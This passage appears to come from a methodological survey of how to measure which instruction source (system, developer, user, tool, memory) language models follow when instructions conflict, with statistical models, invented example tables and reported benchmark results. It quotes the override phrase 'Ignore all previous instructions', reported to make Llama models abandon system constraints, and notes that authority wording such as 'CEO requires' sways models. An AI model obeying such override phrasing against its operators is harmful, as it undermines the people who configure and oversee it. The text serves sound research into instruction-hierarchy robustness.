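Toyoda simulated 2,000 studies for each combination of item count (3, 10 or 15) and number of comparisons per pair (100 to 900). In the worst case, the false-rejection rate of Toyoda's test stayed close to 5%. An earlier test by Haddenhorst and colleagues, whose guarantee excludes win rates near one half, had a false-rejection rate well above 5% in that case, and the rate grew with the sample size. When every pair had a 60–40 split and the items formed a cycle, neither test ever detected an order. When there was a true order and the higher item won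 55% of comparisons in every pair, the earlier test generally detected the order more often. At 65%, Toyoda's test reached high power with fewer comparisons, especially with 15 items.

The theory requires independent replies, so each reply must come from a different scenario. It also requires the same number of replies for every pair. Undecided replies make these totals unequal unless the analyst keeps sampling until they match, as in the invented table. A rejection supports only the claim that some order exists, possibly with ties, and doesn't show which order it is.

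An analyst who named the order in advance can more simply test each of the six expected majorities separately and claim the order only if all six are significant. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because one failed test is enough to rule out the claim. It also works with unequal totals and with intervals from resampled scenarios, so it is probably the better choice for most priority studies.

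### How many replies a close pair needs

Close pairs determine how many replies such a study needs. If a source wins 55% of 400 independent decided replies, the 95% margin of error is about 4.9 points, so the interval just excludes 50%. But a source whose true rate is 55% will score below 55% in about half of all studies of this size, and the interval will then include 50%. An 80% chance of a clear result takes about 780 replies.

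Establishing a whole order takes more data. If the higher source won 55% of conflicts in every pair, a normal approximation suggests that Toyoda's test would need about 850 independent replies per pair for an 80% chance of establishing the order of three sources, and about 1,250 per pair for four.

Published studies are often too small to detect differences like these. In WhoWins, Qwen3-14B without reasoning followed the user over the tool in 52.6% of decided replies. As noted earlier, its replies to user–tool conflicts were worth only about 90 independent ones. With 90 replies, the observed rate has to reach about 60% before its interval excludes 50%. Confirming a lead as small as this model's would take about 1,400 independent replies.

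The same limit appears when the scenarios are split into two halves. On the full set, Laddha and colleagues found a significant lead for the user over the tool in all 14 combinations of Qwen 3.5 model and reasoning setting, but the lead was significant in both halves for only 8 of them.

### Mixtures and pooled cycles

A cycle doesn't rule out strict orders if the order can change from reply to reply. Any one order can satisfy at most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A". Averaging over the replies gives the *triangle inequality* for win rates:

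$$p_{AB}+p_{BC}+p_{CA}\le 2.$$

The same argument in the other direction shows that the sum must be at least 1. *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (Doignon and Rexhep, 2015) tabulates how many conditions a mixture of strict orders has to meet. With up to five sources, the only conditions needed are the triangle inequalities and the requirement that no rate be negative. There are eight triangle inequalities for four sources and twenty for five. With six sources, the full list has 910 conditions of five kinds.

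The last row of the table of transitivity examples breaks the inequality because 70%, 80% and 60% add up to 210%, which is above the 200% limit. No mixture of strict orders could produce those rates. A table can also break the inequality when its outcomes have a clear order. If A beats B in 90% of replies, B beats C in 90% and A beats C in 60%, then C beats A in 40% and the sum is 220%.

Moderate transitivity rules out such failures because it keeps $p_{AC}$ at or above the smaller of the other two rates, which keeps the sum at or below 2. With up to five sources, a mixture of orders can therefore reproduce any table that Bradley-Terry fits, so satisfying the triangle inequalities isn't evidence that the outcomes follow several orders.

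A mixture restricts the rates to a region with edges and corners, which complicates testing the inequalities. Davis-Stober and colleagues note that such models need order-constrained statistical methods. *Is Complexity the Problem?* adds that the ordinary bootstrap can fail at the edges, and uses a modified version that maintains its error rate there.

The next invented example has three task types with equal numbers of trials. Within each type, the model always follows a strict order.

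| Task type (invented data) | Order | System beats user | User beats tool | Tool beats system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output format | System, user, tool | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| File location | User, tool, system | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| First tool call | Tool, system, user | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All tasks together | None | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The pooled rates form a cycle even though the model always follows the order for its task. They sum to exactly 2, the maximum under a mixture of strict orders, so a cycle with equal rates can't be any stronger. If each source beat the next 70% of the time, the rates would sum to 2.1 and violate the triangle inequality, which would mean that at least some tasks lack a strict order.

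The pooled cycle also depends on how many scenarios of each type the benchmark contains. If half the trials were format tasks and each of the other two types made up a quarter, the system would beat the user 75% of the time, the user would beat the tool 75% of the time, and the tool and system would tie. The cycle would disappear even though the model's behaviour was the same. An analyst should therefore repeat the test within each task type before concluding that a model has no order.

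This problem occurs in data on human choices. In a snack experiment that *Is Complexity the Problem?* reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58%, but KitKat over fruit snacks only 61%, which violates strong transitivity. Four groups of people, each with a fixed ranking, would produce the same figures. Differences between people explained the violations well in this experiment and in another on judging images. Differences between scenarios could similarly explain violations in a conflict study.

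### Models told the order outright

Researchers can also write the order into the prompt and test whether a model follows it. In one WhoWins experiment, each instruction had a tier from 1 to 6, and the prompt stated that lower-numbered instructions take priority. The models followed this rule in 50.78% to 98.51% of decided replies. Qwen3.5-0.8B without reasoning scored lowest, barely above chance. Written reasoning helped most of the Qwen models and raised Qwen3.5-122B from 75.67% to 95.44%.

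No model kept even two tiers in order in 95% of its usable replies, and the data rule out a rate that high for each of the 26 combinations of model and setting. In the best case, Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning, much of the shortfall came from undecided replies. It followed the rule in 98.51% of decided replies but only 87.08% of usable ones, which implies that about 11.6% of its usable replies were undecided and only 1.3% followed the wrong tier.

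The size of the gap between tiers apparently made little difference. With the winning tier held fixed, each extra step changed the rate by a reported −1.38 to +2.05 percentage points. Holding the winner fixed matters because a gap of five is possible only between tiers 1 and 6, so simply comparing wide and narrow gaps would mix the effect of distance with any special effect of the number 1.

If those figures hold up, they are hard to fit with a strength model. If tier 1 beats tier 2 in 75% of replies and the tiers are equally spaced, Bradley-Terry predicts that tier 1 will beat tier 3 in 90%. Unequal spacing doesn't solve the problem. If tier 1 beats tiers 2 and 3 equally often, Bradley-Terry must assign those two the same strength, so each should win half of the conflicts between them. A language model that follows the rule well above half the time for every pair, at a rate unaffected by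 the gap between tiers, behaves more like the strict order with slips.

The evidence is strongest for models in the middle of the range. A model that ignores the tiers will show no gap effect, and one that already follows the rule 98% of the time has almost no room to improve. The result also concerns tier numbers that the model could read in its prompt. In the invented table, the higher source wins more often when the two sources are further apart, and the result for declared tiers doesn't rule out the same pattern for real sources.

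Models score much lower on the many-tier benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, but it uses a stricter measure. A reply passes only if it satisfies every winning instruction and, in coding tasks, passes the program's tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall of ten models from early 2026, at 42.7%. Coding tasks have an average of six winning style instructions. A model that satisfied each one 94% of the time, independently, would satisfy all six in about 69% of tasks, close to GPT 5.4's style score of 67.9%. A model can therefore have a low pass rate on this benchmark even if it rarely fails any given instruction.

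Accuracy also fell as the number of tiers rose from 6 to 12, with drops ranging from 6.8 points for Qwen3.5-9B to 24.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning instructions constant, but the six-tier version contained no conflicts and the twelve-tier version contained up to eleven. The drop could therefore come from more conflicts or more text, as well as from the longer order.

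They also changed the privilege numbers randomly by up to three in either direction without altering their order. GPT 5.4's results flipped between pass and fail in 16.4% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6's in 8.0%, although no model's average accuracy moved by more than 4.7 points. A repeat run with the original numbers would show how much of this was ordinary variation between runs. Even if the new numbers caused every flip, that wouldn't show that a larger gap makes the higher-privilege instruction more likely to win, because the changes widened some gaps and narrowed others.

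## Separating an instruction's source from its position, wording and context

A table of conflict outcomes can pass every test for a single ranking even if the ranking has nothing to do with the instructions' sources. The sources usually appear in the same order in every prompt, so the effect of a source is mixed with the effect of its position. Wording and subject can also vary with the source, for example if a benchmark always phrases its system instructions as firm policies. To separate these influences, an analyst has to vary them independently, which the software that formats the prompt doesn't always allow.

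### Fixed places and the reversed order

Suppose the four sources always occupy places 1 to 4, and each place nearer the front adds $g$ to an instruction's strength. If $a_i$ is the place of source $i$, then

$$\text{logit}\,P(i \text{ beats } j) = (u_i-u_j)+g\,(a_j-a_i) = (u_i-g\,a_i)-(u_j-g\,a_j).$$

The predicted win rates depend only on $u_i-g\,a_i$, so they don't change if $g$ rises by 1 and each source's strength $u_i$ rises by its place number $a_i$.

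The strengths for the invented table (system 1.2, developer 0.6, user 0, tool −1.0) were fitted with $g$ set to 0. For any other value of $g$, adding $g(a_i-3)$ to each strength gives the same predictions. The user is in third place, so subtracting 3 keeps its strength at 0. With $g=1.2$, the strengths become −1.2 for the system, −0.6 for the developer, 0 for the user and 0.2 for the tool, which reverses their order.

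| Conflict (invented data) | Strength difference if $g=0$ | Strength difference if $g=1.2$ | Advantage from place | Total if $g=1.2$ | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System against developer | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 64.6% |
| System against user | 1.2 | −1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 76.9% |
| System against tool | 2.2 | −1.4 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 90.0% |
| Developer against user | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 64.6% |
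| Developer against tool | 1.6 | −0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 83.2% |
| User against tool | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 73.1% |

Both sets of values have the same likelihood and the same chi-square, so collecting more replies could not distinguish them. Under the first set, the model roughly follows OpenAI's order. Under the second, it gives tools the most weight and the system the least, and the system wins only because its line comes first.

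The order depends on $g$. The original order holds for any $g$ below 0.6, including negative values. At 0.6, the system, developer and user are tied. Just above 0.6, the user ranks first and the tool last, and above 1.0 the order is fully reversed. These results assume equal steps between places. If each place can have its own effect, the table is compatible with any strengths.

In a regression, the column for place is an exact linear combination of the source columns. Ordinary software drops a column or reports an error, but with a ridge penalty it returns estimates without a warning. A very light penalty that treats $g$ and the four strengths alike gives $g=0.6$ and equal strengths for the system, developer and user, each 0.4 above the tool's. The penalty selected these values because, among the solutions that fit equally well, they have the smallest sum of squared coefficients, so they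 are not evidence of the sources' actual strengths.

### A fixed bonus for coming first

An analyst can estimate a different kind of position effect from the same table. Suppose the earlier instruction gets a bonus $b$ that doesn't depend on how far apart the two instructions are. For the system, developer and user, in that order,

$$\text{logit}\,p_{SD}+\text{logit}\,p_{DU}-\text{logit}\,p_{SU}=b,$$

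because the strengths cancel and leave two bonuses minus one. The invented table gives 0.597 + 0.597 − 1.208, or −0.01, and the other three sets of three sources also give values within 0.02 of zero. Under this model, position has almost no effect and the original order belongs to the sources.

Unlike a fixed bonus, an effect of $g$ per place adds up along a chain, just as strengths do. A fixed bonus therefore stops the logits around a loop from summing to zero, and it can be estimated from how far their sum is from zero.

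But the tests of fit used that same gap as evidence against Bradley-Terry. With three sources there is only one loop, so the analyst can't tell whether a gap comes from a bonus or from strengths that don't add up on the logit scale. Suppose the true model is Thurstone's Case V with no position effect, and the first source beats the second in 90% of replies, and the second beats the third equally often. The formula would then give a bonus of −0.86, which looks like an advantage for later lines but comes entirely from using a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

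Four sources form three independent loops, so we can use one loop to estimate the bonus and the other two to test it. In the altered version of the invented table, the four sets of three sources give bonuses of 1.44, 0.46, 0.48 and −0.49, so a single bonus can't explain why Bradley-Terry failed there.

### Sending each pair in both orders

A better remedy is to send each conflict in both orders. Let $d$ be the difference in strength between sources A and B, and let $p$ be the effect of coming first. A's win rate then has a logit of $d+p$ when A is first and $d-p$ when A is last, so

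$$d=\frac{\text{logit}_{\text{first}}+\text{logit}_{\text{last}}}{2},\qquad p=\frac{\text{logit}_{\text{first}}-\text{logit}_{\text{last}}}{2}.$$

This doesn't require loops or a third source. It doesn't require a larger sample either, because when the rates are near one half, 100 replies in each order estimate $d$ about as precisely as 200 replies in one order would estimate $d+p$.

Laddha and colleagues did this with the operator's line, which they set against a line from the user, a tool or memory. They also sent the same text in two forms. They put the *real* form in the system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) and the *labelled* form in a user message that began with a line such as "Operator policy for this deployment." The table shows how often the operator's line won and the values of $d$ and $p$ calculated from those rates.

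| Model and form of the operator's line | Wins when first | Wins when last | Source effect $d$ | Effect of coming first $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, real | 74.86% | 87.63% | +1.52 | −0.43 |
| gpt-oss-120b, labelled | 67.89% | 54.23% | +0.46 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3-14B without reasoning, real | 8.95% | 50.89% | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Qwen3-14B without reasoning, labelled | 25.24% | 67.99% | −0.17 | −0.92 |

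If the real operator message had always come first, the operator's estimated strength in gpt-oss-120b would have been 1.09 above its rivals instead of 1.52. In Qwen3-14B, it would have been 2.32 below, with about half of that gap due to position. These rates pool three rivals and five types of task, so $d$ and $p$ describe the whole collection rather than any single pair of sources.

The two orders give two rates for two unknowns, so they can't test whether the position effect is the same for every source. The labelled form can test this, and for gpt-oss-120b the effect differs between sources. Coming first puts the real developer message at a disadvantage of 0.43 but gives the same text an advantage of 0.29 when it arrives in a user message. A position effect measured on one kind of message may therefore be wrong for another.

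### When a source has only one possible place

Some models accept a system message only at the start of a conversation. Qwen 3.5's *chat template*, the fixed format that turns a list of messages into the text the model reads, rejects one anywhere else. Laddha and colleagues therefore couldn't send those models a later operator message as a system message.

An analyst can try to estimate the position effect from other sources. In the main WhoWins experiment, the user, tool and memory lines met each other in both orders. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B without reasoning, the first line won 32.97% of the decided replies in those pairings. The operator's line, which always came first, won 34.97% against the same three sources. The two rates differ by only 0.09 in logits, so on this calculation the operator is about as strong as the others and loses mostly because it comes first.

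The calculation assumes that coming first affects an operator's instruction in the system message as much as it affects an instruction in a user message or tool result. The gpt-oss-120b figures show that this assumption can be wrong, and it can't be checked for Qwen 3.5 without changing the template. A business that builds on Qwen 3.5 may not need to separate the effects of role and position, since its system message will always come first and both effects will apply to its policy. Separating them matters more to someone who wants to know whether the model gives any weight to the system role.

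### Position within and between messages

Even with the sources balanced, the effect of coming first can depend on whether the instructions share a message. Laddha and colleagues sent a user's line and a saved memory note in both orders, either inside the same message as the task or as separate user messages. Across the 26 combinations of model and setting, the models followed the first line in 72.42% to 94.66% of decided replies when both lines were in one message, and in 22.95% to 62.65% when they were in separate messages. For Qwen3-14B without reasoning, the rate fell from 84.64% to 25.69%, so the advantage shifted from the first line to the second.

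The same pattern appeared when the operator's policy and the repository's configuration were both in the system message, in either order. The second line won only 10.80% to 36.21% of the time. A benchmark that puts both instructions in one message would therefore suggest that models favour the earlier line, while one that uses separate messages would often suggest the opposite.

The position of the task message also matters. When a user, tool or memory line came after the task message, Qwen3-14B without reasoning followed it over an earlier line in 96.10% of decided replies. When both lines came before the task, the model followed the later one in 74.81% of decided replies. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the model may treat a line after the task as a correction to it. A regression can allow for this with separate position effects for lines before and after the task.

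These results also suggest roughly which values of $g$ are plausible in the invented example. For two adjacent lines in separate messages, the observed rates correspond to an effect between −1.21 and +0.52. The order in the example holds for any $g$ below 0.6, so it would hold if the invented model behaved like one of the tested models. But that range comes only from user messages, and the gpt-oss-120b figures suggest it may not apply to system messages.

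### The chat role and the text label

A system message differs from a user message in its *role*, which the chat template marks in the text the model reads, and usually in its position and wording. Comparing the real and labelled forms of the operator's line in the same position isolates the effect of role, or nearly does.

When the operator's line came first and the task was to call a tool or write a file, the real form won less often than the labelled one in all 26 combinations of model and setting, by 6.41 to 48.75 percentage points. Training on an instruction hierarchy is meant to produce the opposite result, but this happened even in gpt-oss, which had such training.

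The tool definitions, rather than the role, may explain the result. All three chat formats in the study list the tools in the system or developer part of the prompt, so the real operator line is next to the definitions, while the labelled line comes after them. A long list of definitions might make the model more likely to overlook the real operator line, even if the role itself has no such effect.

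The other task types give mixed evidence for this explanation. Two results fit it. In tasks about output format, which offer no tools for the task itself, the real form was not significantly worse in any of the 26 combinations. In tasks about ordering steps or refusing an action, which do offer tools, the real form lost in most Qwen settings. But on gpt-oss the real form won more often in those same tasks, by 19.27 points for gpt-oss-20b and by the 25.5 points already reported for gpt-oss-120b, so tool definitions don't always put it at a disadvantage. Adding unused tools to the format tasks would help test the explanation.

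The role's effect also differs at the end of the conversation. When the message came last, gpt-oss followed a real developer message 25.09 to 32.91 points more often than the labelled text. On Qwen 3, the difference ranged from −17.42 to +2.71 points. A single number for "the effect of the system role" could not summarise these results, even within one family of models.

### The surrounding text

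Most WhoWins instructions are single lines, but a real operator's policy is usually part of a longer prompt. Laddha and colleagues therefore took 50 of the tool and file-writing scenarios and placed each instruction in the middle of realistic text. The operator's prompt was about 200 words long, and the other texts were a user's request, a repository file and a page of dated notes. A program rejected any text that contained the name of one of the tools or a statement about which source should prevail.

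They sent each conflict both with and without this text. On gpt-oss, the operator's line, sent first, lost ground in the longer version.

| Model | Operator wins, line alone | Operator wins, inside realistic text | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.71% | 45.79% | −1.31 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.03% | 70.05% | −0.89 |

With matched scenarios, the falls are 29.77 and 15.12 points. The Qwen models had no common pattern. The operator's win rate fell from 47.39% to 15.38% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B without reasoning, but rose from 9.66% to 26.91% for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning.

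The longer versions also put unrelated rules around the instruction and moved it from the top of the system message to the middle. The rival instructions got similar treatment, so the result shows how the whole contest changed but not which of these differences caused the change. Strengths fitted to one-line instructions can still be badly wrong for a real product, since a change of 1.31 on the logit scale is larger than the whole gap between system and user in the invented table.

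### What the instructions ask for and how they ask

Some instructions win because of their content. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) removed differences in source by putting two opposing personas, such as a buyer's adviser and a seller's adviser, in one system prompt with equal standing. They tested five small to mid-sized models on eight pairs, with the personas in both orders. For each pair, they asked ten questions designed to favour one persona and ten designed to favour the other.

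Across all pairs, the replies that took a side split 52% to 48%. But for the buyer and seller, 48% of all replies took the buyer's side and 14% the seller's. The buyer therefore won 77% of the replies that took a side, a difference of 1.23 on the logit scale. This is almost exactly the system's advantage over the user in the invented table. A preference this strong would badly bias any benchmark that didn't balance which source made which request.

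Lee and colleagues report that the order of the personas had only a small effect, even though both personas were in one message. In WhoWins, by contrast, the first line had a strong advantage. The results may differ because a reply can blend two personas but can't call two different tools first. The studies also used different models, and Lee and colleagues used a language model to judge the replies.

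Changing how the prompt combined the two personas affected the form of the answer much more than which side it favoured. Asking for two simultaneous personas produced more replies that answered separately for each one, while combining their traits without naming them produced more one-sided replies. Wording can therefore change how many replies are decided without changing the balance between the sources. Davidson's model for ties would represent this as a change in $\nu$, which sets how common undecided replies are, with the strengths unchanged.

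Social cues in the text can also matter more than the role. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 100 tasks with six pairs of conflicting constraints, and gave each constraint in a pair the higher priority in turn. According to Laddha and colleagues' summary, phrases such as "CEO requires" inside a single user message influenced the models more than the system role did. If a benchmark's system instructions happen to sound more official than its user instructions, researchers would mistake the effect of that wording for an effect of the source.

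Reversing the assignment also measures the effect of content. If a model's preference for one constraint adds $h$ to its strength, the system's win rate has a logit of $d+h$ when it is assigned the preferred constraint and $d-h$ when it is assigned the other. The half-sum and half-difference again recover $d$ and $h$. Averaging the two win rates, as most studies do, prevents bias towards either source but makes the source effect look smaller. If $d$ is 1 and $h$ is 2, the rates are 95.3% and 26.9%, and their average of 61.1% implies a source effect of only 0.45. An analyst who wants to estimate $d$ should therefore fit $h$ as well as balancing the design.

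### The same-channel control

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also separated an instruction's source from everything else, by swapping which of two conflicting constraints came from the system. It tested eight models on 41 pairs of constraints, such as answering in JSON or in plain English. When only one constraint was present, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the two conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system's constraint ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96%.

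As a control, they also put both constraints in a single user message and measured how often the model followed the first one. They subtract this rate from the rate for a real system-user conflict to get the *System Authority Delta*, which they interpret as the effect of using the system channel.

| Model | System Authority Delta |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
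| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| The two Llama models | −0.26 and −0.29 |

Balp-Straffon and colleagues call the last three models "anti-hierarchy" because these models followed an instruction less often when it came from the system. The WhoWins results suggest that splitting the lines across messages could explain this instead. The control has both lines in one message, while the real conflict has them in two, and this difference alone can change the outcome. For Qwen3-14B without reasoning, moving two lines from one user message into two lowered the first line's win rate by about 59 points. The same subtraction would give that model a delta of about −0.59 without any system message.

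Gemma-3-27B fits this explanation. Its chat template adds the system text to the user's message instead of using a separate system role, so both conditions have the same message structure, and its delta is close to zero. The positive values may also be too low. For gpt-oss-20b, the first line did about 20 points worse in WhoWins when the lines were separated, so its system channel may add closer to 40 points than 20, although the two studies used different instructions. A control with the two constraints in separate user messages would avoid the problem.

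The same study tested five phrasings of the system's line and five of the user's. A system line with the phrase "absolute priority over any user input" raised gpt-oss-20b's system rate by 27 points over the plain version but hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B. A user line that began "Ignore all previous instructions" reduced the system rate to 2% or less in both Llama models but caused no similar drop in the three models at the top of the table.

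Content and wording together predict much of the outcome. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's results, giving it only the pair of constraints, which side each constraint was on, and how each was phrased. It identified the winning side with 80% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### When an interaction rules out a single ranking

All these influences can enter the Bradley-Terry regression as extra terms. Suppose $z$ is 1 if source $i$'s line comes first and −1 if it comes second, $h_i$ is the model's preference for whatever source $i$ asks for, and $x_i$ is 1 if its line uses urgent wording and 0 otherwise. Then

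$$\text{logit}\,P(i \text{ beats } j)=(u_i-u_j)+p\,z+(h_i-h_j)+(w_i x_i-w_j x_j).$$

If urgent wording helps every source equally, all the $w_i$ are the same and wording is a *covariate*, a term the model adds alongside the strengths. If it helps some sources more than others, wording *interacts* with the source. The invented rates below show why the difference matters. The developer's strength is 0.6 higher than the user's when both use plain wording, and urgency adds 1.0 either for both sources or only for the user.

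| Developer's wording | User's wording | Developer's win rate if urgency helps both | Developer's win rate if urgency helps only the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Urgent | Plain | 83.2% | 64.6% |
| Plain | Urgent | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Urgent | Urgent | 64.6% | 40.1% |

When urgency strengthens both sources' instructions, an urgent user instruction can beat a plain developer instruction, but the developer wins whenever the two use the same wording, so it still ranks higher. When urgency strengthens only the user's instructions, the developer wins if both are plain and the user wins if both are urgent. No single ranking describes this model, and a ranking pooled across wordings would depend on how many urgent prompts the benchmark contained, as with the pooled cycles.

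An analyst who tested only the second and third rows could see either pattern and miss the difference that matters. The grid by Balp-Straffon and colleagues has a similar limit, because its system and user phrasings used different words. It shows that the Llama models respond to some user phrasings and hardly at all to the system ones, but not whether the same words would have a different effect coming from the system than from the user.

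An interaction doesn't always change the ranking. For gpt-oss-120b, the effect of coming first changes direction with the form of the operator's line, yet the operator wins a majority in all four combinations of form and order. Only an interaction large enough to change which source wins under matched conditions rules out a single ranking. (For position, where one line has to come first, matched conditions means giving both orders equal weight.)

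To establish such a reversal, the analyst needs a clear majority for one source in one condition and for the other source in another, not just a significant difference between the two rates. For gpt-oss-20b, realistic text reduced the operator's win rate from 75.71% to 45.79%, a drop well outside the margin of error. But with only 50 scenarios, 45.79% isn't clearly below one half, and the operator's line always came first in that comparison. The result shows that the surrounding text affects the operator's advantage, but not that it reverses the ranking.

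## What pairs leave undetermined and what three-way conflicts add

Pairwise win rates don't determine what a model will do when three sources disagree at once, as they can when an agent reads a policy, a user's request and a web page in the same conversation. This is true even if the analyst has controlled for position and wording, by testing every pair of sources in both orders and assigning each request to each source equally often, and has collected so many replies that the win rates are exact.

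### Two models with the same pair rates

The two mixtures of orders below are invented. In each, every reply follows one strict order of the sources A, B and C, and the percentages show how often each order applies.

| Order, highest source first (invented data) | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 25% | 50% |
| B, A, C | 40% | 15% |
| C, A, B | 35% | 10% |
| C, B, A | 0% | 25% |

The orders that put A above B add up to 25% + 35% under Mixture 1 and 50% + 10% under Mixture 2, so A beats B in 60% of replies under both. A and B each beat C in 65% of replies under both mixtures. Because all three rates match, two-way trials cannot distinguish the mixtures, however many are run.

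In a three-way conflict, the reply follows whichever source is at the top of its order.

| Winner of the three-way conflict | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 15% |
| C | 35% | 35% |

A beats each rival more than half the time under both mixtures, but under Mixture 1 it wins the three-way conflict least often of the three. To win, A has to beat B and C in the same reply. The pair rates determine how often A beats each of them, but not how often it beats both at once. Under Mixture 1, A is usually in the middle of the order and never at the bottom, so it usually beats one rival and loses to the other. With these pair rates, A could win anywhere from 25% to 60% of three-way conflicts.

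The six win rates in the main invented table also fit more than one mixture of orders. The earlier mixture of seven orders reproduces them exactly, and so does this one: developer, system, user, tool in 35.5% of replies; user, system, developer, tool in 23%; system, user, developer, tool in 12.5%; system, developer, tool, user in 10%; tool, system, developer, user in 10%; system, tool, developer, user in 7%; and system, developer, user, tool in 2%. The next table shows what each model predicts when all four sources conflict at once.

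| Model of the invented table | System wins | Developer wins | User wins | Tool wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, extended to four sources | 51% | 28% | 15% | 6% |
| Earlier mixture | 64.5% | 12.5% | 13% | 10% |
| New mixture | 31.5% | 35.5% | 23% | 10% |

Under the new mixture, the developer wins more four-way conflicts than the system does, although the system beats the developer in 64.5% of two-way conflicts. No reply ranks more than one source above the system, so its losses to the developer, the user and the tool all fall in different replies, and it loses 68.5% of four-way conflicts in total. If every reply follows a strict order, the system's share of four-way wins must lie between 31.5% and 64.5%, and the two mixtures give these two extremes.

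### Counting the unknowns

Three sources have six possible orders. Their shares add up to 100%, so five of them are free. The pairs supply three numbers, and the three-way conflict supplies two more, because its three shares also add up to 100%. That makes five numbers for five unknowns, and each order's share can be recovered by subtraction. B beats C in the orders A-B-C, B-A-C and B-C-A, and B wins the three-way conflict in the last two, so

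$$P(\text{A, B, C}) = P(\text{B beats C}) - P(\text{B wins the three-way conflict}).$$

This gives 65% − 40% = 25% for Mixture 1 and 65% − 15% = 50% for Mixture 2, as it should.

With more sources, the number of orders grows much faster than the number of possible conflicts. A conflict among $k$ sources gives $k-1$ numbers. Four sources have six pairs, four triples and one set of four, which together give $6 + 8 + 3 = 17$ numbers.

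| Sources | Free shares of orders | Numbers from pairs | Numbers from conflicts of every size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 23 | 6 | 17 |
| 5 | 119 | 10 | 49 |

Even exact results for every possible conflict would therefore leave a four-source mixture undetermined. Suppose one model follows the order system > developer > user > tool in half its replies and developer > system > tool > user in the other half. A second model splits its replies evenly between system > developer > tool > user and developer > system > user > tool. In every two-, three- and four-way conflict, each source wins as often in the first model as in the second. But in the first model, the replies that put the system above the developer also put the user above the tool, while in the second they put the tool above the user.

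An analyst can't detect this link from the winner of a single conflict, because the user and tool can win only when the system and developer are absent. The analyst could instead put two unrelated conflicts in one prompt, with the system and developer disagreeing about field names and the user and tool disagreeing about where to save the file. The two outcomes will be linked if the model applies one order to the whole reply, but that is a further assumption, since it might use a different order for each conflict.

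For many purposes the remaining uncertainty doesn't matter. An analyst who wants to know which source wins a three-way conflict needs only the results of that conflict, not the full mixture behind them. The count mainly shows that a published list of orders and their shares, fitted to four or more sources, is one of many that fit equally well.

### Why pairs can't reveal correlations

Replacing the mixture with Thurstone's normal pulls reduces the number of unknowns, but not by enough. Only the differences between pulls affect who wins. With $k$ sources there are $k-1$ distances between means and $k(k-1)/2$ spreads of differences, one of which can serve as the unit. The total is always $k-2$ more than the number of pair rates. For four sources, that is 8 unknowns and 6 rates. (The earlier count of 12 unknowns for the full normal model also included separate spreads and correlations that no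 choice could reveal.)

The theorem by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues mentioned earlier confirms this shortage for three or more sources. Each pair rate fixes only the ratio of the distance between two means to the spread of the difference between the two pulls. When all the means differ, they change some of the means slightly, then adjust the variances and correlations to restore every ratio. Any small enough change leaves a valid set of normal pulls, so infinitely many sets give the same pair rates.

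The simplest case has three sources with equal means. Every pair then splits 50–50, whatever the correlations are. Suppose all the pulls have the same spread, C's is independent of the other two, and A's and B's have correlation $\rho$. Then C wins the three-way conflict with probability

$$\frac14+\frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

C's chance of winning the three-way conflict is 33% if the correlation $\rho$ between the strengths of A and B is 0, and 43% if it is 0.8. It approaches 50% as $\rho$ approaches 1, because C then effectively has one opponent instead of two.

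Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that adding best-of-three results removes the ambiguity. For three sources, the two independent differences between pulls define a point on a plane. Three lines through the origin divide the plane into six slices, one for each order of the sources. After the plane is rescaled to make the cloud of points round, the pair rates determine the distance from the middle of the cloud to each line. The share of points in the slices then determines the angles between the lines, which give the correlations. With more sources, any two triples that share a pair can be put on a common scale.

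Best-of-three data can therefore settle a question that the earlier discussion of free spreads left open. Sets X and Y both reproduced the invented win rates, but the largest step was between user and tool in set X and between system and developer in set Y. The two sets make different predictions for a conflict among system, user and tool.

| Explanation of the invented table | System wins | User wins | Tool wins |
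|---|---|---|---|
| Set X | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| Set Y | 76% | 22% | 2% |

In 200 decided replies, the tool would win about 15 times under set X and about 5 times under set Y. An experiment of this size is practical and could distinguish the two explanations, which no amount of additional two-way data could do.

The theorem requires that the pulls be jointly normal and that no combination of differences between them be constant. Even then, the data recover only the distances and the spreads of the differences, all in one arbitrary unit, and not each source's own spread. For three sources, the normal model has four unknowns and the pairs and triple supply five numbers, which leaves only one for testing whether the model is right.

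Estimating correlations from a finite sample also requires every order of any three sources to occur with some minimum probability $\gamma$. The number of replies needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows as $\gamma^{-24}$, ignoring logarithms, so halving the rarest order's probability multiplies that number by about 17 million. This is a worst-case bound and a poor guide to how many replies a typical study needs. But a model that almost never ranks a tool above the system would produce some very rare orders, and its correlations would be hard to estimate by any method.

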